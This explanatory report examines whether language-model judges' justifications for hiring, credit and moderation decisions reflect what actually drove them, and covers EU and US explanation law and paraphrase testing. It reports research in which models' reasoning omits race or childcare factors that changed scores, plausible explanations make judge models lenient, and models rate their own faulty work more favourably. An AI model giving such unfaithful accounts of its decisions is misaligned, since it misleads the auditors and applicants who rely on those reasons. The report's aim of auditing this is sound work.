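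An officer who read that remark would know to investigate. But Grok's reasoning about loans often called demographic details irrelevant, and the pipeline counts that as a mention. If the detail changed the decision anyway, the reasoning would be false, not just incomplete. The high rate of mentions therefore shows that Grok's reasoning reveals more of what the model noticed, but it does not show that the reasoning is more faithful about what changed the decision.

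### When the task requires reasoning

A model's stated reasons may be especially unfaithful when it screens applications, because it can make a yes/no decision without writing any reasoning and can easily find plausible reasons for either answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest, but did not test, that written reasoning is a better guide to what drove the answer on tasks that a model can't do without working through the steps. Arcuschin and colleagues cite other researchers who make a similar argument for monitoring models' reasoning on complex tasks.

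Suppose the employer requires five years of warehouse experience and an applicant has had eight short jobs. If the judge can't add up the months without writing subtotals, its answer depends on those subtotals. The officer can then see a mistake in a subtotal, and that mistake is a real cause of the decision. But the childcare gap might still influence which jobs the judge counts as warehouse work. The sum would be correct for the jobs it included, but the text would omit the reason for leaving one out. Arcuschin and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning can be necessary for a task without containing everything the model used.

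Some evidence suggests that reasoning before a verdict can change what the verdict depends on. In Kraisingkorn and colleagues' coupon experiments, the reasoning usually left out past redemptions, but the answers that followed depended less on them, so the omission was partly faithful to what drove the answers.

Karvonen and Marks found something similar with three commercial models. When the prompt included details about the technology company Meta and asked only for "Yes" or "No", the racial gap was 6 to 9 points. When the models reasoned first, there was no measurable gap, so their reasoning was accurate in not mentioning race. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, but the reasoning still didn't mention race. An officer reading both sets of reasoning could not have told which one left something out.

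Models may also be more likely to mention a cue when it is explicit. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that models mentioned explicit cues in text more often than subtle cues in images, and that reasoning models still had trouble mentioning cues that the prompt only implied. A name that suggests an applicant's ethnicity is an implied cue. But the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study never mentioned the labels, which were explicit, so an explicit cue doesn't guarantee that a model will mention it.

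Training a model to reason doesn't reliably make its justifications name what drove the score either. On the loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model trained without that emphasis. Their pipeline found the same number of undisclosed traits in both, although the traits differed. Developers' reports in 2026 discuss how readable their models' reasoning remains, but readable reasoning can still leave out something that affected the score.

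A model's reasoning provides some evidence of bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was correlated with bias in the answers, but the correlation was below 0.6. In a simple linear model, a correlation of 0.6 would explain only 36% of the variation in the answers' bias. An officer who found biased reasoning would therefore have good grounds to investigate, but could not conclude that a decision was unbiased just because its reasoning showed no bias.

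## What a policy check learns from reading a justification

The compliance officer at the hypothetical employer knows that a justification can leave out the factor that changed the score. Nearly all the justifications in the log cite job-related reasons. Whether this should reassure the officer depends on how often decisions that broke the employer's rule come with justifications that look just as good.

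### How much a clean justification proves

Suppose that 95% of the employer's decisions follow the rule that only job-related criteria may count. A justification sounds compliant if it cites only job-related criteria. The judge writes one for 98% of the decisions that follow the rule and for 90% of those that break it. For 1,000 decisions, that gives:

| Justification | Decision followed the rule | Decision broke the rule |
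|---|---|---|
| Sounds compliant | 931 | 45 |
| Does not | 19 | 5 |

Reading a compliant-sounding justification lets the officer raise their confidence that a given decision followed the rule from 95% to 95.4% (931/976).

Bayes' rule shows why the gain is so small. Let $C$ mean that the decision complied, $N$ that it did not, and $J$ that the justification sounds compliant. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid J)}{P(N\mid J)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(J\mid C)}{P(J\mid N)}$$

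The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks impressive. Here the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, which moves the odds from 19 to 1 to about 20.7 to 1.

A counterfactual rerun is a much better check than reading the justification. Suppose that 95% of compliant decisions pass the rerun, but only 20% of non-compliant ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, and a pass raises the officer's confidence that a decision is compliant from 95% to 98.9%. The rerun wrongly fails more compliant decisions than reading the justification does, but it also fails four out of five non-compliant ones.

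These numbers are invented, and the 90% matters most. An operator can't get it from the log, because measuring it requires another way of finding decisions that broke the rule. It may be higher for hidden factors. For the CVs that Karvonen and Marks examined, the models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name had changed the decision. If every non-compliant decision had a compliant-sounding justification, the ratio would be 0.98, and reading one would lower the officer's confidence slightly, to 94.9%.

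Reading the whole log doesn't solve the problem. At these rates, 97.6% of justifications sound compliant. If half of the decisions broke the rule instead of 5%, the figure would still be 94%.

A justification that sounds non-compliant is more useful than one that sounds compliant. It is five times as common among decisions that broke the rule as among decisions that followed it, so finding one raises the probability of a breach from 5% to about 21%. Reading justifications is therefore a reasonable way to find some bad decisions, but it misses too many to clear the rest. In this example it finds only 5 of the 50 breaches.

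### Keyword rules

The cheapest way to check justifications is with a keyword rule, a program that searches every justification for fixed words or patterns. It can flag words such as "childcare" or "pregnant" and check that a justification cites an existing section of the hiring policy.

A policy check that searches for keywords flags both "the childcare gap counts against this applicant" and "the childcare gap is irrelevant", so someone has to read the flagged justifications. It also passes any justification that doesn't mention the gap.

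### Citations on request

If the employer added a line to the template telling the judge to cite the part of the hiring policy that supports its decision, nearly every justification would cite the policy. The instruction makes a citation likely whatever produced the score, so the citation mainly shows that the judge followed a formatting instruction.

Such an instruction can make a log look better while making it weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose that without the instruction, the judge mentions a policy criterion in 60% of compliant decisions and 30% of non-compliant ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a mention raises the officer's confidence that a decision is compliant from 95% to 97.4%. If the instruction raises the two rates to 98% and 90%, a mention raises that confidence only to about 95.4%. The instruction might also lead the judge to apply the policy more often, which would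 be a real improvement, but the officer would have to measure it another way.

Two models can cite the same policy in support of opposite decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. A check for a genuine, relevant citation could pass both justifications. How well a citation supports a decision is also a separate question from whether the decision is right. Human annotators agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of these cases, but they agreed on which had made the better decision in only 40%.

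### Moderation models that return their reasoning

Some moderation models return reasoning along with a policy label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about them, and gives a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says developers can review this reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions, and can decide how, "if at all", to use the conclusions. The download page for the larger version, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists "easier debugging and increased trust in policy decisions" as benefits. It also says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users.

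OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* comes closer to a policy check. It describes a moderation system that logs the model's rationale and policy category for auditing and passes difficult cases to people. It advises operators to have the model decide first and then justify the decision briefly, and to consider requiring it to cite rule numbers. In the guide's short format, the model names a policy category only if it finds a violation, so if it misses a violation, there is no citation to check.

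OpenAI's technical report on both sizes of the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), warns that their reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. An auditor who finds a rule quoted in the reasoning therefore has to check that the policy contains it.

According to the same report, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning. Training a model to write reasoning that looks good could teach it to hide its mistakes, so this choice may keep the reasoning more revealing. But it also means OpenAI did not directly reward the model for describing what led to a label accurately. When the company trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind these models, it rewarded judgements that matched those of human experts.

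The model also produces reasoning when its labels are wrong. In OpenAI's internal test with several policies in one prompt, the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of inputs, so more than half received at least one wrong label. This standard is strict, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in its test.

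Reading a model's reasoning is useful for debugging if bad reasoning sometimes reveals a fault in the policy or the model. But sound-looking reasoning is a good basis for trusting a label only if it is much rarer when the label is wrong than when it is right. The technical report doesn't measure how often wrong labels come with sound-looking reasoning.

### A person reading the justification

Unlike a keyword rule, the officer can compare a justification with the application and notice that it misstates the applicant's years of warehouse work, cites a requirement that belongs to another post, or praises the applicant and then rejects them. This takes effort that readers don't always make. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes earlier studies in which explanations and links to sources helped people rely less on wrong answers, although few people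 inspected the evidence in those sources.

What happens when readers can't check the facts? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each. These are the results for four of the groups, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy figures:

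| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 75.0% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

An ordinary explanation raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable to explanations than that, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Readers accepted right answers at about 1.14 times the rate of wrong ones with no explanation, 1.28 times with an ordinary one and 1.44 times with arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain most of the differences between groups, including the advantage of arguments on both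 sides.

Other experiments with human readers have had mixed results on whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on a model's predictions when it explained them, but their average accuracy did not improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Readers were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% of the time when they also saw its explanation, compared with 60% for the model alone. But when the model was wrong, readers who saw its explanation reached the right answer less than half of the time.

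Training can make explanations more useful to readers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on data about people's decisions. Readers given its explanations reached an accuracy of 63.7%, over 8% better than readers given explanations from models trained with other methods.

The LSAT result may be so good because each LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A compliance officer can check only part of a justification. The application shows whether the applicant's software experience is limited, but nothing in the file shows whether that limitation lowered the score.

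### A second model reading the justification

A second model can compare every justification with its application and the policy, which would take an officer weeks. It can look for the same misread facts and wrong rules. But the justification is also an argument for the decision, and may make the second model more inclined to approve that decision.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this effect in 14 judges that accept both images and text. The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, either alone or with a plain explanation of why the answer was right, and then accepted or rejected the answer. The judges had no answer key. On average:

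| Share rejected | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. Texts written to persuade lowered it by about the same amount, 12.5 points. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers.

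A drop in the rejection of wrong answers can have two causes. The judge may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may have lowered the threshold at which it accepts an answer. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of how correct it looks, and that the judge rejects answers below a threshold. If $R_w$ and $R_r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

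$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[z(R_w)+z(R_r)\big]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and $c$ measures how strict it is. With the average rates in the table, $d'$ rises only slightly, from about 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and then averaged them. On average, $c$ fell by 0.39 (interval 0.29 to 0.50). The average rise in $d'$ was 0.04 (interval −0.16 to +0.26), which is no clear evidence of a change.

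So the judges became more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calculation can't show whether they lowered their threshold or whether the explanation made every answer look better by the same amount, because both would produce the same rejection rates. Either way, an approval became weaker evidence that the answer was right, and a rejection became stronger evidence that it was wrong. Calculated from the average rates, the likelihood ratio for an approval fell from about 1.33 to 1.24, while the ratio for a rejection rose from about 1.8 to 2.4.

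Two controls suggest that the content of the explanation matters, not just the presence of extra text. An empty explanation, which had the usual form but no details about the question, made the judges very slightly stricter, by 0.08. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges stricter, by 0.95 on average, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. But an explanation that fits the answer can persuade judges even when the image contradicts it. When a plausible explanation was attached, judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty.

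The effect varied widely between judges. The eight open models (2 to 32 billion parameters) lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six commercial models lost 4 to 8 points with a plain explanation. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became slightly stricter, rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini went from 61.5% to 67.7%, but it rose by the same amount with an empty explanation, so the content seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 38.5% and also accepted more right answers, so it separated the two better. It improved less with empty explanations. On a second set of images, however, explanations made it accept more wrong answers.

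The study tested whether answers about images were correct, not whether decisions followed a policy, so applying it to the employer's policy check is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because in both cases a model judges a conclusion while reading an argument for it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar pattern with written questions. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges used the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but reasoning that looked good still misled them. The size of the effect on a policy check is unknown.

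Cai and colleagues also tried changing the judges' instructions. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told either to be conservative or to answer the question themselves before judging. Telling them to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one model but lowered it by 1 point for another. In a policy check, answering first would mean having the second model apply the policy to the application before it sees the justification.

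### What to ask the second model

The question also matters. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules on food assistance and public housing. A program applied the rules, so the true reasons were known. In one case, a family had too much in assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

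Three models then judged a sample of explanations for refusals, most of which had several independent reasons. When the prompt asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings hardly distinguished explanations that could lead to an approval from those that couldn't (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When the prompt asked whether changing exactly the stated facts would get the request approved, the AUC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B.

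The employer's officer asks something close to "Are these reasons correct?" about inventory software, and the answer can be yes even when the check misses what matters. It is better to ask what would happen if the facts changed. A second model can answer that question here because it has all the rules. The employer's judge has no such rulebook, so a second model asked whether the applicant would have passed without the childcare gap can only guess how the first model would have scored the changed application.

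### A model reviewing its own output

The simplest option is to use the judge itself as the second reader, by adding a line that asks whether the decision it just made followed the policy. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models are more lenient when they review their own work this way. The study tested ten models on tasks such as rating the correctness of code or the risk of an action, with the work shown either in a new conversation or as something the model had just produced.

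In the code test, ratings from a new conversation separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own earlier message and to 0.89 when it wrote the code and the rating in one reply. Self-review inflated ratings most for faulty code, where a review matters most. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code in one self-review setting. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

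The bias arose mainly when the work appeared in the conversation as part of the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the work made little difference, and more hidden reasoning did not reliably help. For the employer, this means a policy check by the same model should at least start in a new conversation, with the application and decision pasted in as material to review. Khullar and colleagues did not test decisions about people, and a new conversation removes only this bias. If the model penalises childcare gaps when it scores applications, it may also find a rejection based on such a gap reasonable when it reviews the decision.

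Approval from several readers of the same text also adds less than it seems to. Even if a keyword rule, the officer and a second model were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.09, three approvals would raise confidence only from 95% to about 96%. They aren't independent, because all three respond to the same sentences, and if the justification leaves out the gap, none of them can learn of it from the text.

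### What justifications are good for

A justification is most useful when it contains something the reader can check against the case or the policy. A wrong number of years, a requirement from another post or a reason that contradicts the verdict is a defect whether or not it changed the score. The officer can send such a file back without knowing what went on inside the model. In the humanities grants case, the spreadsheet included the rationales, so McDonald could see that several of them didn't support their verdicts. He, and later the court, would have had much less to examine if the spreadsheet had contained only "Yes" answers.

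Justifications can also reveal that a policy is unclear. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's Best Buy example, the justifications showed that the two models differed on what counts as a political risk. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before adopting the policy, to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. If justifications for similar applications use different meanings of "relevant experience", personnel should probably define the term. The justifications don't all have to be faithful for this to work, because staff can test a new definition on the same applications.

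A justification gives the affected person something to contest. An applicant who reads that they have limited experience with inventory software can reply that they used it for six years and point to the line in their CV. With only a score of 3, they wouldn't know what to dispute. Even an unfaithful justification can help the applicant if it gets a fact wrong, because the employer then has to correct it or find another reason.

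The applicant's objection may still not get them an interview. In Arunkumar's experiments, some explanations fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal. For 37% of these, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, though the explanations became longer and usually less precise. This request works best when a fixed set of rules made the decision. The employer can ask its judge to list every reason for a rejection, but the judge may still leave out the childcare gap, and then the applicant can't contest it.

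## What the law requires of the reasons for an automated decision

Some laws entitle people to the reasons for an automated decision. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal, so it matters whether these laws require the factor that actually produced the decision or allow any plausible reason. EU data protection law and US credit law both don't allow a reason that is only plausible, although neither was written with language models in mind. The EU's AI Act is less clear, and it may not yet apply in practice.

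### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

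The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of such decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The invented employer's screening looks like the second, because a program rejects everyone who scores below 4 and the compliance officer only reads the log afterwards.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" appears to give organisations that have a person sign off on the result. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. That point is settled, but it is arguable whether the same reasoning covers a lender whose own staff routinely approve whatever its model recommends.

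### A refused phone contract

The most important judgment on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It declined to say more, citing trade secrets.

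The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The explanation she received therefore could not account for the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had obtained the one that counted against her. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The company had to provide this explanation even if its system was complex.

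For profiling like CK's, the judgment suggests that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender using a language model could find this out by rerunning the model with different data. Copying the model's justification would not be enough, because a sentence about high debts doesn't establish that lower debts would have led to approval.

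The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check that a new explanation was true. The court's expert recommended disclosing the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list. It pointed out that CK could check her personal data under the general right of access, but that right lets her check only the inputs, not the explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

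The duty to explain what actually happened is therefore settled, but individuals have few ways to enforce it. CK could point to a visible contradiction, which most people who receive a plausible justification from a language model can't do.

The meaning of "procedure and principles" is also unsettled for language models. A lender could truthfully reply that it had pasted the whole application into a prompt, asked for a score and refused everyone below 4. This describes the procedure but tells the applicant almost nothing about why she was refused. She has a good argument for a fuller explanation under the judgment, because the court also said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, and that the right to an explanation covers the result as well as the mechanism.

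The GDPR may change. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* on 13 August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it and that further negotiations were likely.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to the Act, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

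Unlike the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Article 86 doesn't use the word "actually". Its wording still favours requiring the stated reasons to be true, because a factor that played no part in a decision is hardly one of its main elements, but this reading is not settled law. The consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people should learn which data the system used and how it reached the outcome.

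The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. For a fully automated credit refusal, the GDPR will usually provide that right already. Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing a model's score.

Formally, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act became applicable. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did so by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not change its wording or start date.

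Article 86 may have nothing to apply to yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One can argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before December 2027. The opposing argument is that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators postponed other provisions by name and would have named Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

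The postponed sections also contain an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, which favours the first argument. If Article 86 applied without that exemption, it would cover more systems now than after the high-risk rules take effect, which would be odd.

The second is the transitional rule in the European Parliament and Council's amendments. For a high-risk system already in service when the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this includes Article 86. A private lender that started using a model in 2026 might therefore never have to give an Article 86 explanation if it made no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new prompt template counts as a significant design change, although it can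 change the decisions.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reason or reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The Act doesn't cover hiring, so the invented employer's applicants could not rely on it.

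The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to relate to, and accurately describe, the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If it used a credit scoring system, it must state every factor that was a principal reason for the decision, even one with an unclear connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.

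Even so, a refusal doesn't always have a single correct principal reason. The commentary allows several ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
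|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 28 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on debt and 10 on credit history, so debt comes first among the reasons. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on debt and 18 on credit history, so credit history comes first. Both methods are acceptable because they use points that the scoring formula added up, whereas a language model's sentence about debt is not based on any such points.

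Regulation B recognises a credit scoring system as statistically sound only if it is derived from data on past applicants, so a general-purpose model with a prompt may not qualify. Regulation B calls every other method "judgmental". For judgmental systems, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. If a model makes the decision, there is no such person. Regulation B still requires the principal reasons, and the commentary still requires an accurate description of them. A lender would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the model "reviewed" the whole file and that any real weakness in the file can serve as a reason.

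In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a decision. The Bureau also warned that explanations produced after the fact are approximations, which lenders must be able to validate. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders could not pick the closest reason from its sample form if that reason did not accurately describe the real one.

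The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered dozens of guidance documents. It said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the compliance burden. It also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", so lenders should check whether the Bureau has reissued either document.

The withdrawal removed the Bureau's clearest statement about complex models, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The Federal Register notice describes guidance as generally non-binding. Enforcement may still be weaker, because the Bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires of it.

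### One refusal with two reasons

Suppose a lender uses a language model to score loan applications from 1 to 5, and a program refuses any application that scores below 4. One applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments and has only 14 months of credit history. The lender's prompt template begins "Assess whether this applicant is creditworthy". The model outputs a score of 2 and lists her debts as the principal reason, and the lender gives that reason in the refusal letter.

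An analyst later runs the same application with a template that begins "Assess this applicant's suitability for credit". The score is again 2, but the model now gives the short credit history as the principal reason. That reason and the earlier one are both true of the applicant.

The second result doesn't in itself make the letter unlawful. The lender has to explain the refusal that took place, which came from the first template. Whether the letter is accurate depends on what drove that refusal, and there are several possibilities:

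- Her debts drove the original refusal, and the new wording made the model give more weight to her credit history. The letter is accurate.
- Both weaknesses were principal reasons under either wording. The letter is true but incomplete. Under US law, this is a clear breach if the model counts as a credit scoring system and probably a breach if it doesn't.
- Her postcode drove the refusal, and the model would have approved her with the same debts and credit history at another address. The letter is inaccurate under US law, even though everything it says about her finances is true. If she asks for an explanation under the GDPR, repeating the letter would not describe the principles actually applied.

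A lender can't tell from the two justifications which of these is true, because a model's stated reasons can vary between runs and omit the factor that changed the score. If the lender copies the first justification into the letter without any other check, the letter may give the wrong reasons.

It is arguable whether a lender breaches the law by relying on luck to give accurate reasons. The withdrawn 2022 circular suggested that it does, because a lender that can't validate its explanations can't know that they are accurate. But Regulation B regulates the content of the notice, so a lender could reply that a correct reason is lawful however it was found. This defence would help little if the reason were wrong, because the accuracy requirement has no exception for complex models.

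In the EU, the applicant could argue that the lender must tell her about the second result. The Court of Justice of the European Union required Dun & Bradstreet to explain a discrepancy between two results. Here, however, the results match and only the reasons differ, so she would be asking a court to extend that judgment. She has a stronger case for learning something about the template, because it is part of the procedure the lender applied. The lender could claim that the wording is a trade secret, but it would then have to show it to the regulator or court.

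In the humanities grants case, McMahon examined ChatGPT's rationales but ruled on other grounds, so the case leaves open whether a model's justification can serve as the legally required reason for a decision.

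## How to test scores and check decisions without relying on the justification

The lender with two justifications for one refusal can get better evidence than either by rerunning the judge on cases it controls and checking the decision against the file. Most of these methods would work even if the model wrote no justification.

### Testing a scoring prompt

The invented employer could test its prompt template on old applications before using it on new ones:

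1. Pick 200 old applications, and keep their text, the model and its settings the same throughout.
2. Send every application twice with the original template.
3. Send every application once with each of four paraphrases.
4. Count the flips at the cut-off between the two runs of the original template, and between the original and each paraphrase.
5. Subtract the flips caused by repetition from the flips that appear with a paraphrase.

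This takes 1,200 calls to the model. Suppose repeating the template flips 6 decisions and a paraphrase flips 22 on average. Rewording then adds about 16 flips per 200 applications, or 8%. The estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for 22 flips in 200 runs from about 7% to 16%. The employer should also count flips to acceptance and flips to rejection separately, since a paraphrase that mostly causes rejections has made the standard stricter.

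Decisions flip most often near the cut-off, so a sample of applications scored 3 or 4 is good for comparing templates but exaggerates how many real applicants a rewording would affect.

The test needs both the repeated prompt and the paraphrases. Repeating the same prompt gives a baseline, as in JudgeSense, for how much scores vary when the wording doesn't change. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a design with only one run per prompt "cannot compute its own noise floor". Without the paraphrases, a judge can look perfectly reliable. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice with the same prompt and gave identical scores, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000.

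Someone has to read the paraphrases before using them. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reworded instructions for robots and had a language model reject any paraphrase that changed the task. One of the researchers then read the 240 approved paraphrases used in the study and judged that 78 (32%) did change it. The rate may be lower for scoring instructions, but four paraphrases take only minutes to check. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the paraphrases should keep the same rubric, inserted text, answer format, amount of reasoning and method of scoring. A change to any of these should be tested separately.

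A test's results apply only to the judge and the kind of material tested. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the prompt's format moved one judge's average result by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. With a different judge and different material, the format mattered less, and on hard queries it had a slight effect in the opposite direction.

### Why several wordings beat several repeats

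An employer that finds too many flips can average several scores for each applicant. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeats of the same wording. If the employer uses $m$ wordings and repeats each one $k$ times, the average score has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mk}$$

More repeats reduce only the part on the right, while more wordings reduce both parts. Suppose that for one applicant the variance is 0.09 between wordings and 0.04 between repeats:

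| Calls | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.09 + 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Five repeats of one wording | 0.09 + 0.04/5 | 0.31 |
| Five wordings, once each | 0.09/5 + 0.04/5 | 0.16 |

Even a thousand repeats of one wording would leave a standard deviation of 0.30.

Suppose this applicant would average 3.7 over all reasonable wordings, and the employer invites everyone who averages at least 3.5. If the errors follow a normal curve, which is only approximately true for whole-number scores, the employer wrongly rejects the applicant 29% of the time with one call, 26% with five calls using the same wording, and 11% with one call for each of five wordings.

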